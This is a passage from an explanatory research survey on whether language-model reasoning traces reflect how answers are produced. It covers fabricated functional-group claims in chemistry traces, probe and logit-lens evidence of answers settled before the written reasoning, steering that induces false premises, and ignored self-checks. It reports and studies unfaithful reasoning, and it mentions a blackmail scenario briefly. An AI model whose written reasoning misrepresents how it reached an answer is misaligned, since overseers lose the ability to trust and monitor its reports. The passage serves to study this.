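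When the models attempted a question repeatedly, at least one answer was often right, but they could not reliably pick it out. In one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. Choosing the most common answer improved results only slightly across the tests, probably because the same wrong answers kept coming up.

Adding "Wait, wait, wait" to make the models reconsider was no better than using the same number of tokens for fresh attempts. In *Self-Correction Bench*, by contrast, adding "Wait" produced large gains. A model can find an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but rereading an invented fact gives it no new evidence.

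The method was also fragile. When an untrained copy of the model wrote the search results, training collapsed after about 100 steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 43.1 to 22.4. In another version, the models learned from their own most common answers. They scored higher, but came to rely too much on their own knowledge and adapted poorly to real searches.

Later projects tie simulated searches more closely to known facts. *SearchGym* (2026) warns that training on mismatched data can reward hallucinations that happen to match the expected answer. It trains models on made-up information they can't have memorised, so they have to use the search tool. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) grades simulated search results against a real tool's response, and checks anything that response doesn't cover against known facts. *DeepStress* (2026) generates documents of varying reliability to test search agents,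 and bases the accurate ones on real evidence where it can.

### Removing the false part

HyDE replaces the imagined passage with real documents, and Fan and colleagues' models often did better when real results replaced the ones they had generated. In the molecule experiment, the model still had the false description when it answered. Liu and colleagues' method falls between these two cases. It selects a statement by how confident the model is in the resulting answer, but a false statement can also make a model confident.

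Putting the truth next to false text does not always lead a model to the right answer. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4, on questions paired with two passages, one written by the model and one from Wikipedia. Only one of the two led the model to the right answer when given alone. With both passages in the prompt, the models answered correctly 71–95% of the time when their own passage was the right one, but only 15–22% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was.

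The preference remained even when a generated passage contradicted what the model had otherwise learned, so agreement with the model's existing knowledge does not fully explain it. The preference seems to arise partly because generated passages resemble the question more closely, and partly because the software had cut the Wikipedia text into pieces, some incomplete. These models are old, and newer ones may handle such conflicts better.

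Gekhman and colleagues tried removing false facts by choosing between whole traces. In a simulation on SimpleQA-Verified, selecting only traces that contained facts gave an expected accuracy of 30.2%, and also requiring every fact to be correct raised this to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same requirement raised it from 58.4% to 59.8%. These gains are modest, and checking required a web search for each fact, so for many questions it would take less work to search for the answer itself.

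## Fabricated chemistry beside correct molecules

Yuan and colleagues gave models unfaithful descriptions of molecules, but did not correct or remove individual errors to see which mattered. Li and colleagues came closer to doing this in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (July 2026). They checked the claims about molecules in the models' traces, then changed parts of the traces to see how this affected the answers.

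Chemistry suits this kind of experiment because a program can check many of the claims exactly. In most subjects, researchers need human readers or another language model to decide whether a sentence in a trace is true.

### Checking a claim against a molecule

Many claims in chemical traces are about functional groups. IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, defines a *functional group* in its glossary as an atom or group of atoms that has similar chemical properties in every compound where it occurs. For example, acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is acidic because of its carboxylic acid group.

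In SMILES, the notation used in the drug-discovery experiment, acetic acid is CC(=O)O. According to Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial*, an equals sign marks a double bond and parentheses enclose a branch. The notation usually leaves out hydrogen atoms. CC(=O)O describes a carbon joined to a second carbon, which has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another. Matching numbers show where a ring closes, and lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, so benzene is c1ccccc1.

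Adding one more C gives CC(=O)OC, methyl acetate, which is an ester and contains no carboxylic acid. A program can tell the two apart with SMARTS, a language for describing patterns in molecules. Daylight's *SMARTS Examples* gives the pattern for a carboxylic acid as `[CX3](=O)[OX2H1]`. It matches a carbon with three neighbours, double-bonded to one oxygen and single-bonded to another that carries a hydrogen. Acetic acid fits, but methyl acetate does not, because its second oxygen carries a methyl group instead of a hydrogen.

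Suppose a model writes that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid and then correctly answers CC(=O)OC. Chemistry software can show that the claim is false without judging the rest of the reasoning. It can also check an answer that the model writes in a different form. For instance, ethanol can be written as CCO or OCC, so the software converts both to one standard form before comparing them.

### Models, tasks and fabricated claims

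Li and colleagues tested three chemistry models, Chem-R (8 billion parameters), ChemDFM-R (14 billion) and ether0 (24 billion), and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), which introduced ether0, reports that reasoning models can solve chemical problems that other models often cannot, which gave some reason to expect the reasoning traces to matter.

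Each model answered 16,107 prompts from twelve tasks:

- Text-to-molecule generation, with 3,300 prompts, asks for the SMILES string of a molecule described in words.
- Molecule-to-text generation, also with 3,300 prompts, asks for a description of a given molecule.
- Retrosynthesis, with 5,007 prompts, asks which starting materials could produce a given molecule.
- Nine smaller tasks, with 500 prompts each, ask the model to generate, edit or optimise a molecule according to instructions.

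The researchers searched the traces for claims using a list of names and synonyms for functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule. They then checked each claim against the structures with a pattern or another exact test. A claim counted as fabricated only if nothing relevant to the task supported it. In text-to-molecule generation, a claimed group counted as supported if it appeared in the question, the model's own answer or the correct molecule. These fabrications are false content rather than false reports of actions.

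The Hugging Face page for *Chem-R-Faithful*, a retrained version of Chem-R, reports that 22.56% of the original model's claims across the twelve tasks were fabricated. Only 40.63% of the original model's traces had a fabrication score of zero.

A larger share of Chem-R's claims lacked support in retrosynthesis than in text-to-molecule generation. The score is based on the share of a trace's claims that lack support, multiplied by 75 for text-to-molecule generation and by 60 for the other tasks. Chem-R averaged 6.7 in text-to-molecule generation and 15.1 in retrosynthesis. Ignoring extra penalties for some kinds of claim, roughly 9% of the claims in an average trace were unsupported in the first task and 25% in the second.

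### Fabrications in correct responses

In text-to-molecule generation, 13% of Chem-R's responses contained both a fabricated claim and exactly the right molecule, which is about 31% of its exactly correct responses. The correlation between fabrication and correctness was below 0.02. If both were yes-or-no measures, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that accuracy differed by only about two percentage points between traces with and without fabrications.

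However, the correlation may understate how often fabrications accompany errors, because a claim counts as fabricated only if neither the model's molecule nor the correct one supports it. When the model is wrong, the claim is checked against two different molecules, but when the model is right, they are the same molecule. The checker is therefore more lenient with wrong answers.

Even a true correlation of zero would not prove that fabrications have no effect. They could help on some questions but also appear more often on hard ones, and the two tendencies could cancel out.

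Larger general-purpose models also give correct chemical answers after faulty working. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fill in a template with the intermediate steps of each solution. A program then checked the steps. The models correctly judged whether two SMILES strings described the same molecule 86.9% of the time on average, but all the checked steps matched the reference solution in only 29.9% of cases.

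A different but valid line of reasoning could fail to match the reference. However, the models did no better on checks that needed no reference, such as whether a SMILES string was valid, and passed all of these checks about 30% of the time. The standard is strict, since one bad step fails a trace, and questions with only two possible answers can often be guessed correctly. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 96.7% of these questions correctly but matched every reference step in only 45.0% of cases, a gap that is hard to explain by guessing.

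### Changing the names of functional groups

To test whether claims about functional groups affected the answer, Li and colleagues first measured changes in log-probability under teacher forcing. They took text-to-molecule traces without fabrications and replaced one correct mention of a functional group with a wrong one. The answer's average log-probability per token fell by 0.0007, compared with 0.20 when they made the same kind of change in the question.

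Over an answer of 40 tokens, these averages add up to −0.028 and −8, so the edit to the trace would make the answer about 3% less likely, while the edit to the question would make it about 3,000 times less likely. The small effect of the edit to the trace is partly expected, because the trace could mention the same group elsewhere and the question might name it too.

In the second, harsher test, the researchers corrupted every functional-group name in the trace and counted how many originally correct answers became wrong. In separate versions, they corrupted the group in the question or replaced the whole trace with one about another molecule.

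| Change | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Functional-group names in the trace corrupted | 5.1% |
| Whole trace replaced with another molecule's | about 30% |
| Functional group in the question corrupted | 41.3% |

The 5.1% and 41.3% come from a paired comparison on the same questions, but they don't measure the importance of the trace and the question on equal terms, because changing the question also changes the right answer. If the researcher changes a request for an ester to one for an amide, a suitable amide correctly answers the new question, but the test counts it as wrong. The 41.3% is more useful for checking that the names of functional groups in the question affect the model's answers. A general failure to process those names therefore can't explain why changing them in the trace has so little effect.

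Replacing the whole trace reduced accuracy much more than corrupting the names did, so something else in the trace must affect the answer. Yet about 70% of the answers remained correct when the trace was about the wrong molecule. In those cases, the model could evidently answer from the question itself, and it may have detected that the trace did not match.

### Drafts of the molecule

Chem-R often writes draft SMILES in its traces before giving the final answer. Li and colleagues replaced these drafts with valid SMILES for the wrong structure and left the prose unchanged. This made 11.4% of the answers that had been correct wrong. Corrupting the functional-group names in the same set of traces made 5.7% wrong.

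The model used unfinished pieces of the molecule from its drafts, not only complete answers it could copy. Of the Chem-R traces with drafts, 77% contained only part of the structure, and corrupting the draft in these traces still made 11.5% of the answers wrong.

Li and colleagues also tried masking the draft (replacing it with a placeholder), which did less damage on these questions than a wrong draft. Both changes removed the information in the original draft, but the wrong draft did more damage because the model followed the wrong structure at least some of the time. The draft was the part of the trace that the model used most, and a false statement there could mislead it.

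The researchers then used saliency to look for the same pattern in other models. Saliency measures how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to tiny changes in a token's internal representation. In Chem-R, pieces of SMILES had 2.5 times the saliency of an average token in the trace, while words for functional groups had less than the average. In ether0, pieces of SMILES had 1.6 times the average saliency and functional-group words had 0.6 times.

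ChemDFM-R, by contrast, wrote SMILES in only 8% of its correct traces, and corrupting these drafts made 7.3% of the answers wrong. Its answers seemed more sensitive to names, positions and descriptions of the molecule's core structure, though the evidence is weaker because the token categories did not separate these cues cleanly. High saliency also doesn't prove that changing a statement would change the answer. There is no corresponding test of ether0 with altered drafts.

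Li and colleagues conclude that a chemical trace is a workspace for building the molecule, and that its prose is an unreliable account of how the model reached the answer. The results support this fairly well for Chem-R, where the functional-group claims mostly don't affect the answer and the drafts sometimes do, though nearly nine in ten correct answers stayed correct despite a wrong draft.

### Why the drafts might matter more than the prose

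A claim that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid narrows the possibilities only a little, because so many molecules contain one, and the question may already have mentioned the acid. A piece of SMILES specifies atoms and how they connect, and the model can reuse it directly in the answer, which is in the same notation.

Chem-R's training may have added to the difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Chem-R*) trained it on reasoning traces written by a larger model, which they had given the correct functional groups and the final answer. They then removed the answer from each trace, had the model produce it again from the reasoning, and kept the trace only if the answer was still right.

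The teacher therefore didn't need its functional-group analysis to find the molecule, and Chem-R may have learned to write similar analysis without using it. A trace that spelled out large parts of the structure would have passed the filter more easily than one that only listed functional groups. This selection could have taught Chem-R to rely on drafts, although Wang and colleagues did not test which parts of the traces were responsible.

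The correct information was clearly important for producing good training examples. When the teacher worked without it, Chem-R's accuracy before the final stage of training fell from 0.35 to 0.07 in text-to-molecule generation and from 0.69 to 0.13 in predicting reaction products. Because the teacher lacked both the functional groups and the answers, these results can't show how much harm false claims about functional groups would do by themselves.

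### Whether any of the false claims helped

Li and colleagues' flip tests could not have found a helpful false claim, because they covered only questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers also replaced true claims with false ones, but did not remove or correct the fabrications the models had written themselves. As in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences might have more effect than inserted ones. The study is good evidence that false claims about functional groups can be harmless, but it provides no evidence that they improve answers.

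The flip tests also miss any effect that a claim had on later steps in the trace, because the model rewrote only its answer. If a claim about a carboxylic acid had led the model to include the acid in its draft, the acid would still be there after the researchers corrupted the claim.

The number of false claims is uncertain as well. One of the researchers, a chemist, checked 257 claims that the program had found and judged that it had identified 249 (96.9%) correctly. Nobody counted the claims it had missed. The program also can't assess broader statements, such as an explanation of why a reaction happens, so the share of correct answers with some false statement in the trace could be well above 31%.

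Chem-R gained little or no benefit from reasoning in text-to-molecule generation. On Wang and colleagues' test, the finished model had an accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.43 after only the first stage of training, which used questions and answers without reasoning. ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, another chemistry model, scored 0.53 by answering directly. If the traces as a whole don't improve accuracy on this task, the false claims in them are unlikely to improve it much.

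This doesn't contradict the finding that Chem-R uses its drafts. A model trained to build a molecule in its trace may depend on that work even if another model can do it internally. Reasoning may also be more useful for other tasks. In choosing reagents for a reaction, Chem-R's accuracy was 0.69 with all three stages of training and 0.59 without the stage that taught it to reason. Li and colleagues' retrained model, Chem-R-Faithful, made far fewer fabrications and performed about as well, which is a further hint that the fabrications were unnecessary.

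An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives slightly more support to the idea that flawed intermediate claims can be useful. When asked directly whether two SMILES strings matched, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 63.7% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 86.3% when it had to fill in the template first, even though all the steps passed the checks in only about 24% of cases.

The gain may have come from the correct steps, or from the order in which the template made the model work. Guo and colleagues didn't replace the faulty steps one at a time, but they did give the model some correct intermediate results, chosen so as not to reveal the answer. Accuracy then rose to 100%, higher than with the model's own working, although results that help this much probably come close to revealing the answer.

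## Steps written after the answer is settled

Chem-R kept about 70% of its correct answers when its trace described the wrong molecule, so it evidently did not need the original trace for most of them. If a model has settled on an answer by the second line of a trace, a false statement in the tenth line can't have helped the model find it. Researchers estimate when a model settles on an answer from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

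### Reading an answer from activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every possible next token.

The logit lens applies this last operation to an earlier layer, as if it were the final one. If h is the hidden state after layer ℓ and W is the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

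p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "B" has a high probability long before the trace mentions B, the model seems to favour B. The lens needs no training, but it can miss an answer stored in a form that only later layers convert into a token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They record the hidden state at the same point in many questions, note which answer the model eventually gave, and look for a direction that separates the hidden states by answer. One version finds this direction by subtracting the average hidden state before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. The more closely a new hidden state points in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a "yes".

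A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, a probe predicted whether a trace would succeed before the model had written any tokens, and it outperformed a classifier that used only the text. The model's activations may have already encoded the answer, or just the difficulty of the question.

### Comparing activations with the written trace

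*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026) applied the logit lens to nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, the researchers checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the trace so far. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement was highest, at 91.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 and tested on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. It was lowest, at 4.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on the planning benchmark ProsQA.

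The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common type, at 58.0%, was text written after the model seemed to have settled on its answer. Another 19.9% were sudden changes in the lens reading with no visible progress in the text, and 15.5% were confident disagreements between the lens and the text.

The 58.0% figure may be too high. The stated rule for this type requires a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the correct answer's probability, but it doesn't require that probability to be high, so a step could qualify if the answer had appeared in the text while the lens reading stayed low. In Gemma 3 27B, which compresses its output probabilities, all 5,880 mismatches received this label. Leaving that model out lowers the figure only to 56.5%, but the same problem could affect other models.

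The lens also tracked only the correct answer, so a firm commitment to a wrong answer would look like no commitment. It may also detect when a model is ready to write an answer, rather than when it has worked the answer out. In one problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16, but the lens still gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, where the model stated that the minimum was 16.

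### "Confabulated" steps can be true

The study calls the steps in its largest group "confabulated" because the model writes them after its answer is settled, whether or not they are false. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model had to find which of five students ran fastest. The lens gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step. The model then calculated the students' speeds over ten more steps, and the study counts all ten as confabulated even though they are correct.

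Other late steps contain false claims. On a physics question, the lens gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps, while Llama 3.1 8B's written calculation gave 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. The study did not count how many of the steps were true, so the 58.0% does not measure how often models write falsehoods.

To test whether these steps affected the answer, the researchers took 1,733 traces and replaced one such step in each with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so most single steps made little difference.

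The average also hides larger effects in opposite directions. Replacing the step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark, but raised it by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them. The original text apparently helped on the first task and hurt on the second, even though the model seemed to have already settled on an answer.

In another test, the researchers cut the trace at one of these steps and made the model answer. It was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut at a random step. They take this as evidence that the steps were unnecessary. But they had chosen the step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so part of this gain is to be expected. The advantage over cutting one or two steps away was only 2.8 points, and there was none on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

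### Whether traces help most when they are least aligned

Five of the models were also tested without a trace. Their accuracy averaged 27.0%, compared with 68.6% with one. The gain tended to be larger where the lens and the text agreed less, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 model-benchmark pairs. If this held generally, a trace could be very useful even though it is a poor record of when the model found its answer.

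However, the correlation depends on ProsQA. Without that benchmark, it is +0.09, indistinguishable from zero. On ProsQA, the models were almost never right without a trace and right more than 94% of the time with one, although the lens detected the answer well before it appeared in the text.

The study treats ProsQA as the clearest case of a real trade-off. But the result is puzzling, because a model that can't answer without a trace presumably benefits from the trace's first steps. Perhaps one or two written steps are enough, or the direct answers may have failed for another reason, such as their format. The later text wouldn't have to be useful in either case.

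### Scoring the effect of each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of steps by editing them. They changed the numbers in a step by up to 3 in either direction, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. They then added the cue "The final result is" and measured the probability of the answer the model had given after its full trace.

They made each comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Write C for the earlier steps, C′ for their altered version, s for the step, s′ for its altered version and y for the model's original answer. The score, which they call the True-Thinking Score, is

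½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

The second comparison is there because a useful step can seem to have no effect when other text contains the same information. In a post about the first version of the study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish between steps that are needed along with earlier ones to reach the answer and steps that could lead to the answer in place of the earlier ones. A correct recalculation could replace the original calculation, so altering it may change nothing while the original is still there.

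Suppose a model works out a mean as 17 and then calculates it again. Altering the second calculation lowers the probability of 17 from 0.96 to 0.94 if the first is intact, but from 0.70 to 0.10 if the first is also altered. The second calculation's score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.60, which is 0.31. Testing it only with the first calculation intact would have made it look almost useless.

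Many real steps scored close to zero, and Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning that the edits moved the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations.

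That word is too strong for some of the steps. The software prompts the model for an answer right after the step, so the score leaves out any effect the step has through later text. Early in a hard problem, the model may be unable to answer no matter what the step contains, in which case even an essential step would score close to zero. Later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation.

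Unlike Δ log p, the score also doesn't show whether a step makes the answer more or less likely, and it applies to the model's own answer rather than the correct one. A false step that misleads the model can score as highly as a true one that helps it.

Removing many steps together is a better test of whether they are redundant, because the deleted steps can't substitute for one another. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer again, its accuracy stayed mostly the same. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps instead.

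They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of these shortened traces. Its traces on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but their figures give a reduction of one third. Even a one-third reduction is a sign that many of the steps were unnecessary, at least for problems this model could usually solve.

### Checks that the model ignores

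In the post, Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of a small Qwen2.5 model's self-checking steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of a small Nemotron model's. In one trace, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote that it would calculate this more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005.

These models did write out their checks, rather than falsely reporting that they had checked, but the checks may contribute no more to the answer than a false report would. When researchers altered the steps before such a check, the model could follow the altered numbers to a wrong answer, even though the correct check was still in the trace.

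Zhao and colleagues then tried steering the model to use the checks it had ignored. They subtracted the average hidden state of steps that scored zero from the average for steps that scored at least 0.9, and added the resulting direction to the hidden states of the ignored check. In the best layer, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers.

It is unclear how much of this came from the model starting to use the check. In a related test, the researchers tried to make models disregard an altered step that had led them to a wrong answer. Adding a random direction of the same size corrected between 20.6% and 76.5% of the answers, depending on the model and benchmark. The 51% would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for a random direction in the same experiment.

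The opposite test, which started from cases where the model had answered correctly despite an altered step, gave clearer results. On MATH, steering the small Qwen2.5 model to use that step made 49.8% of its answers wrong, compared with 2.0% when steering in a random direction. The effect was smaller for a Llama model, at 14.0% compared with 5.0%. So the same false statement can leave an answer unchanged or make it wrong, depending on how the model processes it internally.

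### Predicting the answer before the trace begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that models had settled on before writing any reasoning. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models two-choice questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible.

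Probes trained on the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace, had a ROC-AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. ROC-AUC is a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Scores were lower on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88.

Logical deduction was also the task where traces helped most. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4% of questions correctly without a trace and 89.6% with one. On anachronisms, its accuracy was 87.4% without a trace and 87.8% with one. The probes therefore worked best on tasks where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy least.

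In multiple-choice questions, a preference may form even earlier. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports that models from three families encode how correct each option seems, partly at the punctuation mark after it.

To test whether the direction also influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the wrong answer. They added a multiple of the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. For every model and task, this changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. The random direction often changed close to half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing.

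*ChainSearch* (2026), which uses an artificial reasoning task, also found that activations carry information about whether a trace will succeed. It cautions, however, that a direction that predicts success may not be the best one for steering the outcome.

### False premises that come from the answer

When steering changed an answer, it often changed the reasoning as well. One model correctly answered no when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. A puzzle about golfers stated that Mel had finished above Ada, but a weakly steered model wrote the reverse, which supported the wrong answer.

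GPT-5-mini judged whether each steered response contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from the text before it. Cox and colleagues had it assess 200 responses twice to check its consistency. The first assessment gave these results.

| Reasoning after steering | Responses out of 200 |
|---|---|
| False premise, and the answer follows | 47 |
| False premise, and the answer does not follow | 108 |
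| True premises, but the answer does not follow | 40 |
| True premises, and the answer follows | 5 |

The judge must have made mistakes in the last row, since all the answers were wrong. The second assessment gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. Cox and colleagues call only the first row "confabulation", so their use of the word implies a false statement, unlike its use in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. The second row is large partly because strong steering makes a model's reasoning incoherent.

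In the Messi example, the push towards "yes" seems to have produced the premise as well as the answer. If so, the usual reading of a trace, in which the premise leads to the answer, is backwards here. Very few false statements about Messi would make a free throw plausible, and the model wrote one of them. Random damage to its knowledge wouldn't explain that well.

The false premise might still have influenced the answer once it was in the text. Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token, including those of the final answer, so they could not separate the premise's effect from the direct effect of steering. An experimenter could test this by stopping the steering after the false premise and letting the model finish. If it still answered "yes", the premise would be enough to mislead it, and if it went back to "no", the premise would have had no effect. The 40 responses with true premises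 show that steering could change the answer without any false statement.

All of this steering was towards wrong answers, but a model that already favours the correct answer might also invent a fact to support it. For example, when asked whether Messi could have taken a penalty kick, it might name the wrong club for him. The false statement would then come before a correct answer without having helped to produce it.

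### A leaning can still change

One objection to these studies is that a probe may detect a leaning rather than a decision. To test this, Cox and colleagues again used questions the models had answered correctly, and replaced each trace with an ellipsis or, in a separate test, with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the wrong answer.

| Task | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
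|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the trace, and the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly. Yet a misleading trace changed most of those answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning that later text can overturn it. So a false statement that comes after a model has apparently settled on an answer may have no effect only because it agrees with that answer or is too weak to change it.

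A model can also lean towards a wrong answer, which later text could correct. Cox and colleagues could not have observed such a correction in their replacement tests or steering experiments, because both began with correct answers.

The results may apply less to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than steering in a random direction. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write because their training rewards traces that lead to good answers.

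*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions that mainly required recall, probes could predict the final answer far earlier than a monitor given only the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the models did more of their reasoning in the trace. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

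Results depend heavily on the probe's design. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that one of Boppana and colleagues' probes was 87.98% accurate on MMLU and another only 31.85%.

Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change in the model's preferred answer. This can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' ignored checks, because a response may contain both a real change in the preferred answer and several checks that make no difference. Late statements, true or false, are therefore more likely to affect the answer on hard questions, where it is more often not yet settled.

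## Unrelated reasoning and filler text

A reasoning step might improve a model's answer even if the model doesn't use the step's content, because the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. A false statement could therefore raise accuracy compared with answering immediately, and a row of dots might raise it just as much.

### Mazes with checkable traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, since revised), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues from Kambhampati's research group trained small language models to find paths through mazes. The models have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started with random weights, so they had no earlier training on ordinary text. Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free squares and walls, and the model has to write a path from a start square to a goal.

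Most of the models learned to write a trace before the path, in the format of a standard search algorithm called A*. The algorithm keeps a list of squares it has found but not yet explored, and gives each square n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the number of moves that would be needed from n to the goal if there were no walls. A square that is 7 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 7 + 5 = 12. The algorithm explores the square with the lowest score, adds its free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The trace records each square the algorithm adds or explores, with its coordinates and both parts of its score.

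A program then replays the model's trace and rejects all of it if any step is malformed, enters a wall or explores a square that is not on the list, or if the search leads to a different path from the one in the answer. This test is strict, but it avoids generous readings of vague prose.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues compared three kinds of training data. The first had only mazes and correct paths, and the second added the correct trace for each maze. For the third, they shuffled the traces between mazes, so each trace described a search of another maze but the path after it was still correct. Each training set had 500,000 mazes, either without loops (made with Wilson's algorithm) or with randomly placed walls. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each type that the models solved.

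| Training mazes | Training text before the path | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

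The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They wrote plausible searches of other mazes, and typically erred by exploring a wall or a square that was not on the list. Yet the swapped-trace model solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the correct-trace model and 10.0% for the model that wrote no trace.

The lead of 3.4 points is too small to show that swapped traces are better. When the researchers retrained the random-wall model from different starting weights, again on correct traces, its score on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 64.9%. The results on caves, which random-wall models had not trained on, are stronger evidence. Models trained on correct traces solved 62.1% of caves, and those trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%. With different starting weights, the figures were 66.3% and 87.8%.

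Even models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. This was rare on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct paths followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on searches of limited length and then gave it harder mazes. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2% on the hardest group, and only 51.8% of its correct paths there followed a valid trace.

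Swapping only some of the traces did more harm than swapping all of them. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when none or all of them were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to use traces that are always relevant or to ignore traces that never are, but it can't easily learn which to do from a mixture.

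### Why swapped traces might help

A swapped trace contains no information about the path that follows it, so the model must gain from it in some other way. It may do useful calculations while it writes the irrelevant tokens, or it may learn from the traces during training how mazes work in general, such as which squares are neighbours. The model trained only on paths had much less text to learn from. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by having the swapped-trace model answer after a row of dots, or with no trace.

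Models trained on correct traces may have done poorly in caves simply because they had to search the maze. On difficult or unfamiliar mazes, they often kept writing until they reached their limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a valid path. Among the random-wall models, a malformed step was the first error in 31% of responses from the correct-trace model, but in only 4% from the swapped-trace model. The swapped-trace model did not need to get the search right, so its advantage may come from avoiding a difficult task at which the other model often failed.

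The evidence for swapped traces is weaker in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the searches written out in English.

| Training text before the path | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct trace | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped trace | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

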